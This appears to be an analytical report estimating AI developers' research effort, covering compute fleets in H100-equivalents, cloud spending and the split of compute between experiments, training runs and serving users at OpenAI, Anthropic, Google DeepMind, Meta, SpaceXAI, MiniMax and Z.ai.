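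The effective-researchers formula corrects an R&D budget for skilled pay but not for the price of compute. Dividing each part of the budget by its own price corrects for both:

researcher-years = staff spending ÷ yearly cost of a researcher

chip-hours = compute spending ÷ price of a chip-hour

Chip prices matter a great deal here, and rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026. The example below applies that increase to made-up figures for a developer whose R&D budget doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion. Chip-hours are in H100-equivalents.

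| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff spending | $3 billion | $5 billion | 1.67-fold |
| Yearly cost of a researcher | $1 million | $1.25 million | 1.25-fold |
| Researcher-years | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1.33-fold |
| Compute spending | $7 billion | $15 billion | 2.14-fold |
| Price of a chip-hour | $2.00 | $2.60 | 1.30-fold |
| Chip-hours | 3.5 billion | 5.8 billion | 1.65-fold |

A chip that runs all year provides 8,760 chip-hours, so the developer's computing power grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to about 660,000. Neither its computing power nor its staff doubled, although its budget did.

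To get a single figure, one can weight the growth of each input by its share of the budget:

growth in effort = (growth in researchers)^s × (growth in chip-hours)^(1−s)

Here s is the average staff share of the budget over the two years, 27.5 percent. The result is 1.33^0.275 × 1.65^0.725, or about 1.55. Research effort therefore rose by about 55 percent while spending doubled.

If the price of a chip-hour had instead fallen by a quarter, to $1.50, the same $15 billion would have bought 10 billion chip-hours, and effort would have grown 2.3-fold. The effective-researchers formula gives 1.6-fold growth in both cases.

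These weights are suitable if developers can replace researchers with computing power, or the reverse, to a moderate extent. If every experiment needed fixed amounts of both, extra chips would be of little use without extra people, and the growth in effort would be closer to the 1.33-fold growth in researchers. It is therefore safer to report the two quantities separately as well.

The choice of chip price can also cause large errors. Anthropic typically contracts for computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so a rise in market prices affects only the part of its bill that isn't already fixed. After such a rise, dividing the whole bill by the current market price would undercount the chip-hours it bought.

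Anthropic's compute costs rose 77 percent from the previous quarter in the third quarter of 2026, to $9.9 billion, but the amount of computing power it bought probably grew more slowly. Of that total, $5 billion was for short-term computing power, which cost well above the price in its long-term contracts. If the short-term price was twice the long-term one, which is a guess, the same computing power would have cost about $7.4 billion at long-term prices. Anthropic would then have bought about 32 percent more computing power than in the second quarter, assuming it paid long-term prices for everything in that quarter.

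A similar correction for OpenAI can only be rough. Suppose 70 percent of its R&D expense went to compute in both years, the cost of a researcher rose by 20 percent from 2024 to 2025, and the price of a chip-hour fell by 20 percent. Under these assumptions, its researcher-years doubled, its chip-hours tripled, and its research effort grew about 2.7-fold, slightly more than its R&D expense.

### How fast R&D spending has grown

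OpenAI's R&D expense grew 2.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, the only two years in Zitron's figures. The closest figure for 2026 is OpenAI's planned spending on compute, which is about triple the 2025 level but includes the cost of running models for users.

Anthropic's figures go back further but also include the cost of serving its models to users. Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $7 billion on compute in 2025, 16 times as much as in 2023. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion, 4.3 times as much as in the same months of 2025.

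Combined spending on all R&D at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon grew 1.5-fold, from $173 billion in 2022 to about $259 billion in 2025. These totals include Amazon's data center costs.

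## How does Epoch AI estimate how much computing power a company uses?

AI developers rarely publish how many chips they use, so outsiders estimate the number from electric power, cloud bills or chip purchases. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) makes these estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the new name of xAI. For the end of 2025, its central estimates run from about 0.6 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI. The evidence is fairly good for those two companies. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the estimates depend largely on guesses about how the parent company divides its chips.

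Each estimate covers all the computing power a developer has available, for serving customers as well as for research.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five companies that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It reported that capacity in terms of electric power, with 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert those figures into a number of chips.

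To begin the conversion, Epoch AI considers whether OpenAI's figure covers only the power for computing equipment, called IT power, or also the power for cooling and other needs. A data center's total power is typically 1.1 to 1.7 times its IT power, and OpenAI didn't specify which it was reporting. Epoch AI assigns a 90 percent chance to IT power, partly because technology companies usually quote that figure. Epoch AI also allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way and for some error in OpenAI's own count. These adjustments nearly cancel out, and the median estimate for the end of 2025 is 1,950 megawatts.

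Rounding hardly affects the 2025 figure, but the 2023 figure of 0.2 gigawatts could be rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25. OpenAI's power capacity therefore grew between 7.6-fold and 12.7-fold over the two years, with a central estimate of 9.5-fold.

Epoch AI then divides the power among types of chip. OpenAI has mostly rented Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so the mix of chips it added in a given year was probably similar to the mix Nvidia was selling. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 watts each. The H100s would account for 60 percent of the power. If OpenAI added 100 megawatts that year, Epoch AI would assign 60 megawatts to H100s and 40 to A100s, enough to run 40,000 chips of each type.

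In the actual model, each chip's power figure includes a share of the power used by its server and other computing equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt of GB200s therefore provides about 1,210 H100e, about 75% more than a megawatt of H100s.

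The estimate depends heavily on which chip generation filled the new data centers. OpenAI started 2025 with about 384,000 H100e and added roughly 1,300 megawatts. It would have finished the year with about 1.3 million H100e if all the new chips had been H100s, or nearly 2 million if they had all been GB200s.

This is why the model needs a deployment lag between sale and installation. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so a longer lag means OpenAI was still installing the older generation for more of 2025. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of one. The true lag probably varied, since overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months in early 2025.

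The median estimate of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, and 90 percent of the simulations fall between 1.25 and 2.19 million. The estimate for the end of 2023 is 103,000 H100e. Computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years while electric power grew 9.5-fold, because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

### From dollars to chips

The other method starts from what a developer pays cloud companies. Epoch AI uses it for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2024, because no estimate of the company's power capacity exists for that date.

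Press reports put Anthropic's cloud spending at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. These are totals for whole years, but the size of the fleet at the end of December depends on the rate of spending at that moment. If spending grew at a constant exponential rate through both years, the rate at the end of 2024 was:

year-end rate = 2024 spending × (g × ln g) ÷ (g − 1)

Here g is the ratio of the second year's spending to the first year's, which is 2.72 for Anthropic. The formula gives about $4 billion a year, which is 60 percent more than Anthropic spent in 2024 because its spending was rising throughout the year.

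Epoch AI's central assumption is that spending grew somewhat faster within 2025 than the two totals imply. This puts more of the 2025 spending late in the year and less at the start, which lowers the spending rate at the end of 2024 to $3.58 billion.

The next step is to divide by a price. One-year rentals of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, because it signed longer contracts and rented cheaper chips designed by Google and Amazon. On the other hand, its bill may include services other than chips. Epoch AI settles on a median of $1.95 per H100e-hour. With 8,760 hours in a year, the calculation is:

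$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90 percent interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000 H100e. Much of that width comes from uncertainty about the rental price. The same spending would have rented about 272,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour but only 163,000 at $2.50.

Prices are an even bigger problem in 2026. SpaceX agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwell chips equivalent to around 280,000 H100e, which would make the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Long contracts in August 2025 cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. Dividing Google's payments by a 2025 price of $1.45 would give an estimate of about 870,000 H100e, three times the likely number.

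### Anthropic at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2025 comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic's computing capacity look small, so Epoch AI's model uses a range of about 1 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Anthropic's chips also differ from OpenAI's. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that provides roughly 750 H100e per megawatt, while its Nvidia and Google chips provide about 980. The blended figure is 865 H100e per megawatt, which puts the fleet at 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate by only 15 percent.

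Individual data centers offer a partial check. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips. Anthropic probably also uses a campus in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e. Anthropic also rents many Nvidia and Google chips, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible.

### Laboratories inside larger companies

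For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI starts from the chips that the parent company owns, subtracts those not yet installed, and estimates the lab's share of the rest. It uses this method because the labs don't pay a cloud company for most of their chips, and neither parent company publishes its lab's power capacity.

Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were probably running. Half of Google's computing power goes to its cloud business, but Google hasn't made clear whether that means half of the electricity, the cost or the operations per second. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the half Google uses internally, which comes to 46 percent of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that DeepMind used closer to 2 million.

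A comparison with Anthropic gives the 35 percent figure some support. Anthropic probably sold more AI services to businesses than Google did, and it probably used less than 1 million H100e to serve all its customers. Google therefore probably used less than 1 million H100e to serve Gemini to businesses, out of the 1.6 to 2 million in its cloud half.

The 57 percent figure is harder to defend. One piece of evidence for it is that Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on what it calls Alphabet-level activities, mostly shared AI research. That is close to OpenAI's R&D expense, so DeepMind may have had a similar amount of computing power for research. The industry analysts SemiAnalysis go further and estimate that DeepMind's training took 40 percent of all Google's computing power. If the cloud business took half, only 10 percent would be left for Google's consumer chatbot, search, advertising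 and everything else. At least one of the two figures must measure something other than what it appears to.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which 1.7 million were probably running. The largest uncertainty is again the share that went to frontier AI instead of the recommender systems behind its social networks. Meta said that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business, but frontier AI could still have received most of the AI spending. If 70 percent of capital spending went to AI, the other 30 percent would count toward the core business. Recommender systems would then need only another 21 percent of the total to give the core business a majority, which would leave up to 70 percent of the AI spending for frontier AI. Epoch AI's median estimate for the frontier AI share is about half, with a range from 33 to 80 percent.

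Meta had also begun renting chips, but Epoch AI used the accounts of one supplier, CoreWeave, to show that Meta could not have rented many by then. CoreWeave's revenue was $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 65 percent of that, and no other customer accounted for more than 10 percent. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of what it would pay once the contract was in full operation.

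SpaceXAI's computing power was much easier to estimate, because SpaceX has published the number of chips in its two large data centers near Memphis. The main uncertainties are how many of the newest chips were running on the last day of 2025 and how many chips the company rented elsewhere.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90 percent interval, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
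|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 3.1-fold |

The growth rates are less certain than they look in the table. Anthropic's 2024 figure is based on spending and its 2025 figure on power, so any difference between the two methods is counted as growth. Epoch AI calls its guess at DeepMind's 2024 share "fairly unprincipled".

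### Models that run on other companies' clouds

Customers can use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic's models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It is debatable whether the cloud chips that run the models for these customers should count toward the developer's total.

Epoch AI follows each company's accounts when deciding which chips to count. Anthropic pays for this computing power, so its total includes the chips, which make up roughly 10 percent of its fleet. Microsoft paid for the chips that ran OpenAI's models on its cloud and, until 2026, passed on 20 percent of the revenue to OpenAI, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total. Its high estimate is that including them would add 25 percent. An earlier version gave 25 percent as the likely figure and 50 percent as the upper limit.

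This choice makes the two companies look closer than they would under a uniform rule. In the published figures, OpenAI has about 1.5 times as much computing power as Anthropic. Excluding these chips for both companies would raise the ratio to about 1.6, and including them for both, using the 25 percent estimate, would raise it to about 1.8.

It is better to leave out chips that a cloud company uses to run a developer's models when measuring research effort. The developer may not control those chips, in which case it can't move them to research when customer demand is low.

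### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI calculates its H100e figures from each chip's rated peak speed for 8-bit operations, which are calculations on numbers stored in only 8 bits. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these a second and a Trainium2 about 1,300 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 H100e.

A chip's usefulness depends on more than its peak speed at arithmetic. When a language model writes text, the chip often spends more time reading from memory than calculating, so a chip with faster memory can do more work than another with the same H100e rating. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. If researchers increasingly use their chips to run agents or generate synthetic data, H100e will understate the growth in what those chips can do.

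The unit also measures the computing power available, whether or not it is used. A chip that sits idle while a team fixes a failed experiment counts the same as one that runs all day. Epoch AI doesn't try to estimate how busy the chips are.

### How well the two methods agree

OpenAI is the best test because both methods can be applied to it in two years. According to press reports, it spent $6.8 billion on cloud services in 2024 (coincidentally the same as Anthropic in 2025) and $16.3 billion in 2025.

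| OpenAI's fleet | Power method | Spending method |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.24–2.17 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |
| Growth in 2025 | 4.5-fold | 3.2-fold |

The power and spending methods give results for 2025 that are only 6 percent apart, but the methods are not fully independent. Epoch AI interpreted OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because the result then fits the spending estimate better. If OpenAI had meant total power, the power method could give a result as low as about 1 million, well below the spending estimate. The agreement is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was reporting IT power, but it can't also count as a separate test of the final number.

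For 2024, the spending method gives a result about a third higher than the power method. The intervals overlap, so the two results are compatible, but together the differences have a large effect on estimated growth. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the exact dates needed, while the spending method requires assumptions about prices and about how spending changed within each year. That preference seems right, though a cautious estimate of OpenAI's growth in 2025 would be three- to fivefold instead of exactly 4.5-fold.

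### Press figures against company accounts

The spending figures came from journalists before the companies' accounts became available, so it is now possible to check them.

According to Zitron, OpenAI had $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft in 2025, including $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue. These two add up to $16.6 billion, about 2 percent more than the $16.3 billion the press reported for all of OpenAI's cloud spending.

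However, the two figures cover different things. The press figure should include chips that OpenAI rented from companies other than Microsoft, but the Microsoft total doesn't. The Microsoft total may include payments unrelated to chips, such as Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. These differences work in opposite directions and could be similar in size. The accounts show that $16.3 billion is about right, but it could still be a billion or two too low.

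Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to a draft of its prospectus that Reuters reviewed, as relayed in *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026). The press figures were $6.8 billion for 2025 and $2.5 billion for 2024. The 2024 figures nearly match, since a third of $7.33 billion is about $2.4 billion.

For 2025, the prospectus figure is 8 percent higher than Epoch AI's, well within the 20 percent error that Epoch AI allows for these figures. Part of the gap may exist because "compute and infrastructure" could include costs beyond cloud rental. Another possible cause is that Epoch AI based its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending on projections the company made in December, before the year had ended.

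Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's in press reports, yet its estimated computing power at the end of the year was 68 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggested that Anthropic's spending might have come late in the year, and the prospectus supports this. Anthropic spent $4.38 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra, which leaves about $2.95 billion, or 40 percent of the year's total, for the last quarter.

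Anthropic spent $3.39 billion in the following quarter, and its yearly rate of spending at the end of 2025 was about $12.7 billion. At the long-contract prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, that would have rented 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e. This estimate is a little below the power method's 1.19 million but well inside its interval, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo.

Late spending explains only part of the gap. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily through 2024 and 2025, it reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025, and Anthropic's rate was 52 percent of that. The rest of the gap would disappear if Anthropic paid about $1.22 per H100-equivalent hour and OpenAI paid about $1.60. That difference is believable because many of Anthropic's chips were cheaper Amazon and Google designs.

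Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024 also fits Parekh's figures. By those figures, Anthropic's compute bill for the first quarter of 2025 was $0.94 billion, a yearly rate of almost $3.8 billion. Spending was rising quickly, so the rate on January 1 was probably a little over $3 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of $3.58 billion may be slightly high, but its range of $2.7 to $4.5 billion includes the likely rate.

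### How fast fleets and compute spending have grown

None of these series goes back to 2022. The longest one for computing power is OpenAI's, which grew 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. The central estimates for all five developers add up to about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 6.1 million a year later, a 4.2-fold increase.

Epoch AI has not published fleet estimates for the end of 2026. Some outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by then. Combined with more efficient chips, that would roughly quadruple their computing power again.

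Spending figures are more up to date. Epoch AI's growth rates of about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI date from November 2026. Anthropic's spending rose 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, and its annualized spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about 90 times its 2023 spending. OpenAI's spending rose 2.4-fold from 2024 to 2025, and its planned spending for 2026 would be more than seven times its 2024 spending.

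## How much computing power goes to experiments rather than to serving users?

OpenAI spent about two thirds of its 2024 computing budget on experiments, meaning all R&D compute other than final training runs. The share was probably smaller in 2025, because the cost of serving users grew faster than research spending.

No leading developer regularly publishes how much of its computing power goes to experiments. Outsiders estimate it by separating R&D from serving, with help from company accounts and press reports, and then subtracting the cost of final training runs from R&D. That cost has to come from estimates for individual models.

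### OpenAI's computing budget in 2024

Epoch AI based its breakdown on reports in The Information and The New York Times about documents that OpenAI gave to investors in September 2024. The reported compute costs for 2024 were:

- $3 billion for training models
- $1.8 billion for inference
- $1 billion for research compute, amortized over "multiple years"

Amortizing a cost spreads it over several years in the accounts, so OpenAI's $1 billion charge for research compute in 2024 could represent more than $1 billion of computing power. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion and total R&D compute at $5 billion, compared with nearly $2 billion for serving users. Epoch AI combined training and research because it is not known how OpenAI distinguishes them.

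The two-year period is a guess, but the split doesn't depend on it much. R&D accounts for 74 percent of the compute budget assuming two years, 80 percent assuming four years, and 69 percent if $1 billion was the full cost.

The figures also rely on projections for the last quarter of 2024, and they presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI checked the figures against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would leave a margin of about 50 percent, which is plausible.

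### What the final training runs cost

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million, or a tenth of its spending on R&D compute. The estimate covers models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, because models come out some time after they are trained. Those models include GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, a preview of the reasoning model o3, and the video generator Sora Turbo.

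Most of the money went to GPT-4.5, a very large model that probably trained from May to September 2024. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips it ran on than about the number of operations, so it calculated the cost directly:

cost = chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

The low and high values below are Epoch AI's 10th and 90th percentiles. The middle value is their geometric mean, a reasonable midpoint for quantities that multiply together.

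| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost of the run | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If their errors are independent, the cost has an 80 percent chance of being between about $205 million and $750 million. The most uncertain input is the number of chips, which Epoch AI estimated partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona.

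The other models account for roughly $100 million. Their ranges are even wider in relative terms. For example, the high estimate of the operations used to train Sora Turbo is a hundred times the low one.

Final training runs were almost certainly a minority of R&D compute. If GPT-4.5 cost $750 million and the other models $100 million combined, final runs accounted for 17 percent of the $5 billion spent on R&D compute. Even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.19 billion and R&D compute totaled only $4 billion, the share would be about a third.

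### MiniMax and Z.ai

That comparison covers one company in one year, which could be an exception. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on R&D compute in their prospectuses. Both companies also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final training runs and repeat the comparison.

For these models they started from the number of operations in each training run:

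cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assume both companies used Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 25 percent utilization, a run of 10^24 operations would need about 1.1 million chip-hours, or $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 10 percent utilization, it would cost $5.6 million.

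| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations, mostly with prices between $1.50 and $3 and pretraining utilization between 15 and 35 percent. Each simulation applies one price and one utilization rate to every model, so an error in either affects the whole total instead of averaging out.

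Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces its successful attempts, uses chips less efficiently. The study's main text assumes utilization of 5 to 20 percent for this stage, but its appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. The lower range would roughly triple the stage's cost.

The share of R&D compute that went to final training runs is least certain for MiniMax, because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that training this model cost $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That is probably too low, because the R&D total still includes experiments for Hailuo. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, final runs would have taken nearly half of MiniMax's R&D compute.

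MiniMax's R&D total may also be wrong. Denain and Wu give $141 million for twelve months, while another Epoch AI analysis gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. One of the periods is presumably mislabeled. If the nine-month period is right, the full-year total was higher and the share spent on final runs was lower. Z.ai's total leaves out the cost of hardware the company owned.

These shares of spending would differ from shares of operations performed, because researchers leave chips idle between experiments, while they debug code, and after jobs fail. If final runs took 10 percent of spending and achieved 35 percent utilization, while everything else achieved 20 percent, final runs would perform about 16 percent of the operations.

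A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from their papers, from their models' behavior, or just from knowing that something works. Final training runs should therefore take a larger share of its R&D compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because it covers only three companies and the ranges are wide.

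### When final runs shrink and research grows

Outsiders can often estimate the cost of a company's largest training run, but that cost would have been a badly misleading measure of OpenAI's research effort in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, although OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion that year.

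This happened because researchers found ways, around September 2024, to use much more compute in post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behavior. Until then, developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a run with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could replace one with $200 million and $2 million.

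Making the techniques work took many experiments, especially on larger models. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors to release something soon. Epoch AI thinks the company therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could, instead of waiting until it could do so on a model as large as GPT-4.5.

### How developers divided their compute in 2025

For 2025, figures are available for four developers.

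| Company | Period | R&D compute | Serving | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| OpenAI (expenses to Microsoft) | 2025 | $10.59 billion | $6.05 billion | 64% |
| MiniMax | January to September | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Information reported $4.1 billion as the cost of training Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI treats all of it as R&D compute. The $2.7 billion for serving users is a less direct estimate. Anthropic reportedly expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 percent, so delivering its products would have cost the other 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI assumes that this was all inference compute. If it included other costs, R&D's share of compute spending would be higher than 60 percent.

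OpenAI's figures come from the audited statements that Zitron obtained. He thinks the $10.59 billion most likely refers to training models. That is 64 percent of the table's two amounts combined, or 62 percent of the $17.2 billion in total expenses to Microsoft.

The $6.05 billion under cost of revenue may include more than computing power. OpenAI had agreed to give Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, and it could reasonably have recorded those payments as a cost of revenue, though Zitron's figures don't show whether it did. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, which relays his earlier reporting, puts the payments at $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first three quarters of 2025.

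OpenAI's 2024 accounts are consistent with the payments being in cost of revenue, but they don't prove it. Cost of revenue that year was $2.65 billion, $850 million more than the reported cost of inference. That difference could include Microsoft's $494 million, but it could also include customer support and payment processing.

If the serving cost includes the payments to Microsoft, removing them raises the R&D share. If the payments came to $1.3 billion in 2025, serving would have cost about $4.8 billion, and R&D would have taken 69 percent of the compute. If they were 20 percent of OpenAI's $13.07 billion in revenue, the R&D share would be about 75 percent.

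Other evidence suggests a lower share for R&D. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's 2025 compute as split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference from August to December 2025, when its revenue was $6 billion. The estimate covers both free and paying users and assumes that inference costs rose in proportion to revenue. At the same ratio, inference for the whole year would have cost about $8.7 billion, just over half of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud services.

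Both sets of figures can be roughly right if OpenAI recorded some of the cost of free users under R&D or marketing. Its total cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, so at least $1.2 billion of an $8.7 billion inference bill would have to be recorded elsewhere. The earlier projection of $9 billion for R&D compute, or 55 percent of cloud spending, falls between the two. A reasonable range for OpenAI's R&D share in 2025 is therefore one half to three quarters, with 62 percent near the middle.

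### What is known about 2026

Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 went to R&D, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which draws on the company's prospectus. Anthropic estimates that less than a third went to serving customers.

Serving users took a surprisingly small share for a company whose revenue had grown 14-fold in a year. It would have cost Anthropic less than $3 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, or at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue. The 2025 estimate was 60 cents, although the two figures may not cover the same costs. If the change is real, Anthropic could greatly increase its sales and still put most of its computing power into research.

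The split may have changed in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power. If it needed that capacity for customers, serving took a larger share than in the first half of the year.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measurements to help the public follow AI development. The company has also published a breakdown of its R&D compute. In the week of July 13 to 20, AI-driven research took about 12 percent and safety work about 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Some R&D compute is therefore inference by AI agents doing research, which would be easy to mistake for serving users.

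### How serving can inflate the total

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 for experiments, 10,000 for final training runs and 30,000 for serving. Customer demand then quadruples, so the developer adds 90,000 chips for serving. Its fleet has grown by 90 percent, but it runs no more experiments than before. An analyst who assumed that experiments still took 60 percent of the fleet would estimate that they used 114,000 chips, almost twice the real number.

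OpenAI's spending on cloud computing rose 2.4-fold in 2025. Spending on serving users grew between 3.4-fold and 4.8-fold, depending on which 2025 estimate is right, while spending on R&D compute grew only 1.5-fold to 2.1-fold. The growth in total compute spending therefore overstated the growth in research compute.

Growth in total compute can also understate growth in research compute. It would do so slightly for Anthropic if the company's R&D share rose from 60 percent in 2025 to about two thirds in early 2026. Revenue growth is an even less reliable guide to this split, because a developer can raise its prices or make its models cheaper to run.

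### Should training and serving cost about the same?

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should spend similar amounts of compute on training and inference, because they can partly replace one with the other. This is a theoretical reason to expect that serving users won't take up nearly all of a developer's compute.

A developer can train a small model on more data than usual until it performs as well as a larger one. This uses more compute in training, but the small model needs less to run. A developer can also use less compute in training and more for each answer, by letting the model reason at length or make several attempts. Epoch AI cites a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, who found that each such technique can typically cut either training compute or running compute by about a factor of ten, while increasing the other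 by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it trains with ten times as much compute, it can serve users at the same quality with a tenth of the inference compute. It then uses 10 units for each, and its total falls from 101 to 20.

The exchange rate need not be one for one. Suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^b lets the developer divide inference compute by 10^a without any loss of quality. If it currently spends T on training and I on inference, moving a distance t along this tradeoff changes its total to:

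total = T × 10^(bt) + I × 10^(−at)

At the cheapest allocation, a very small move in either direction leaves the total unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero at t = 0 gives bT = aI, and therefore:

training share = a ÷ (a + b)

If a tenfold increase in training compute saves tenfold on inference, half of the compute should go to training. If it saves a hundredfold, the exchange rate is two to one in orders of magnitude, and training should get two thirds. A developer with 300 units would then put 200 into training. If it had split them equally, it could have reached the same quality with about 283 units by training more and using less compute for inference. One side should be ten times as large as the other only if the exchange rate is also about ten to one, and Epoch AI found no evidence of rates that extreme.

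The 2025 figures for the two large developers fit this prediction fairly well. R&D compute was about 1.5 times serving compute at Anthropic and between one and three times at OpenAI. MiniMax's ratio of 3.7 to 1 fits less well, and Z.ai's ratio of 20 to 1 contradicts the prediction.

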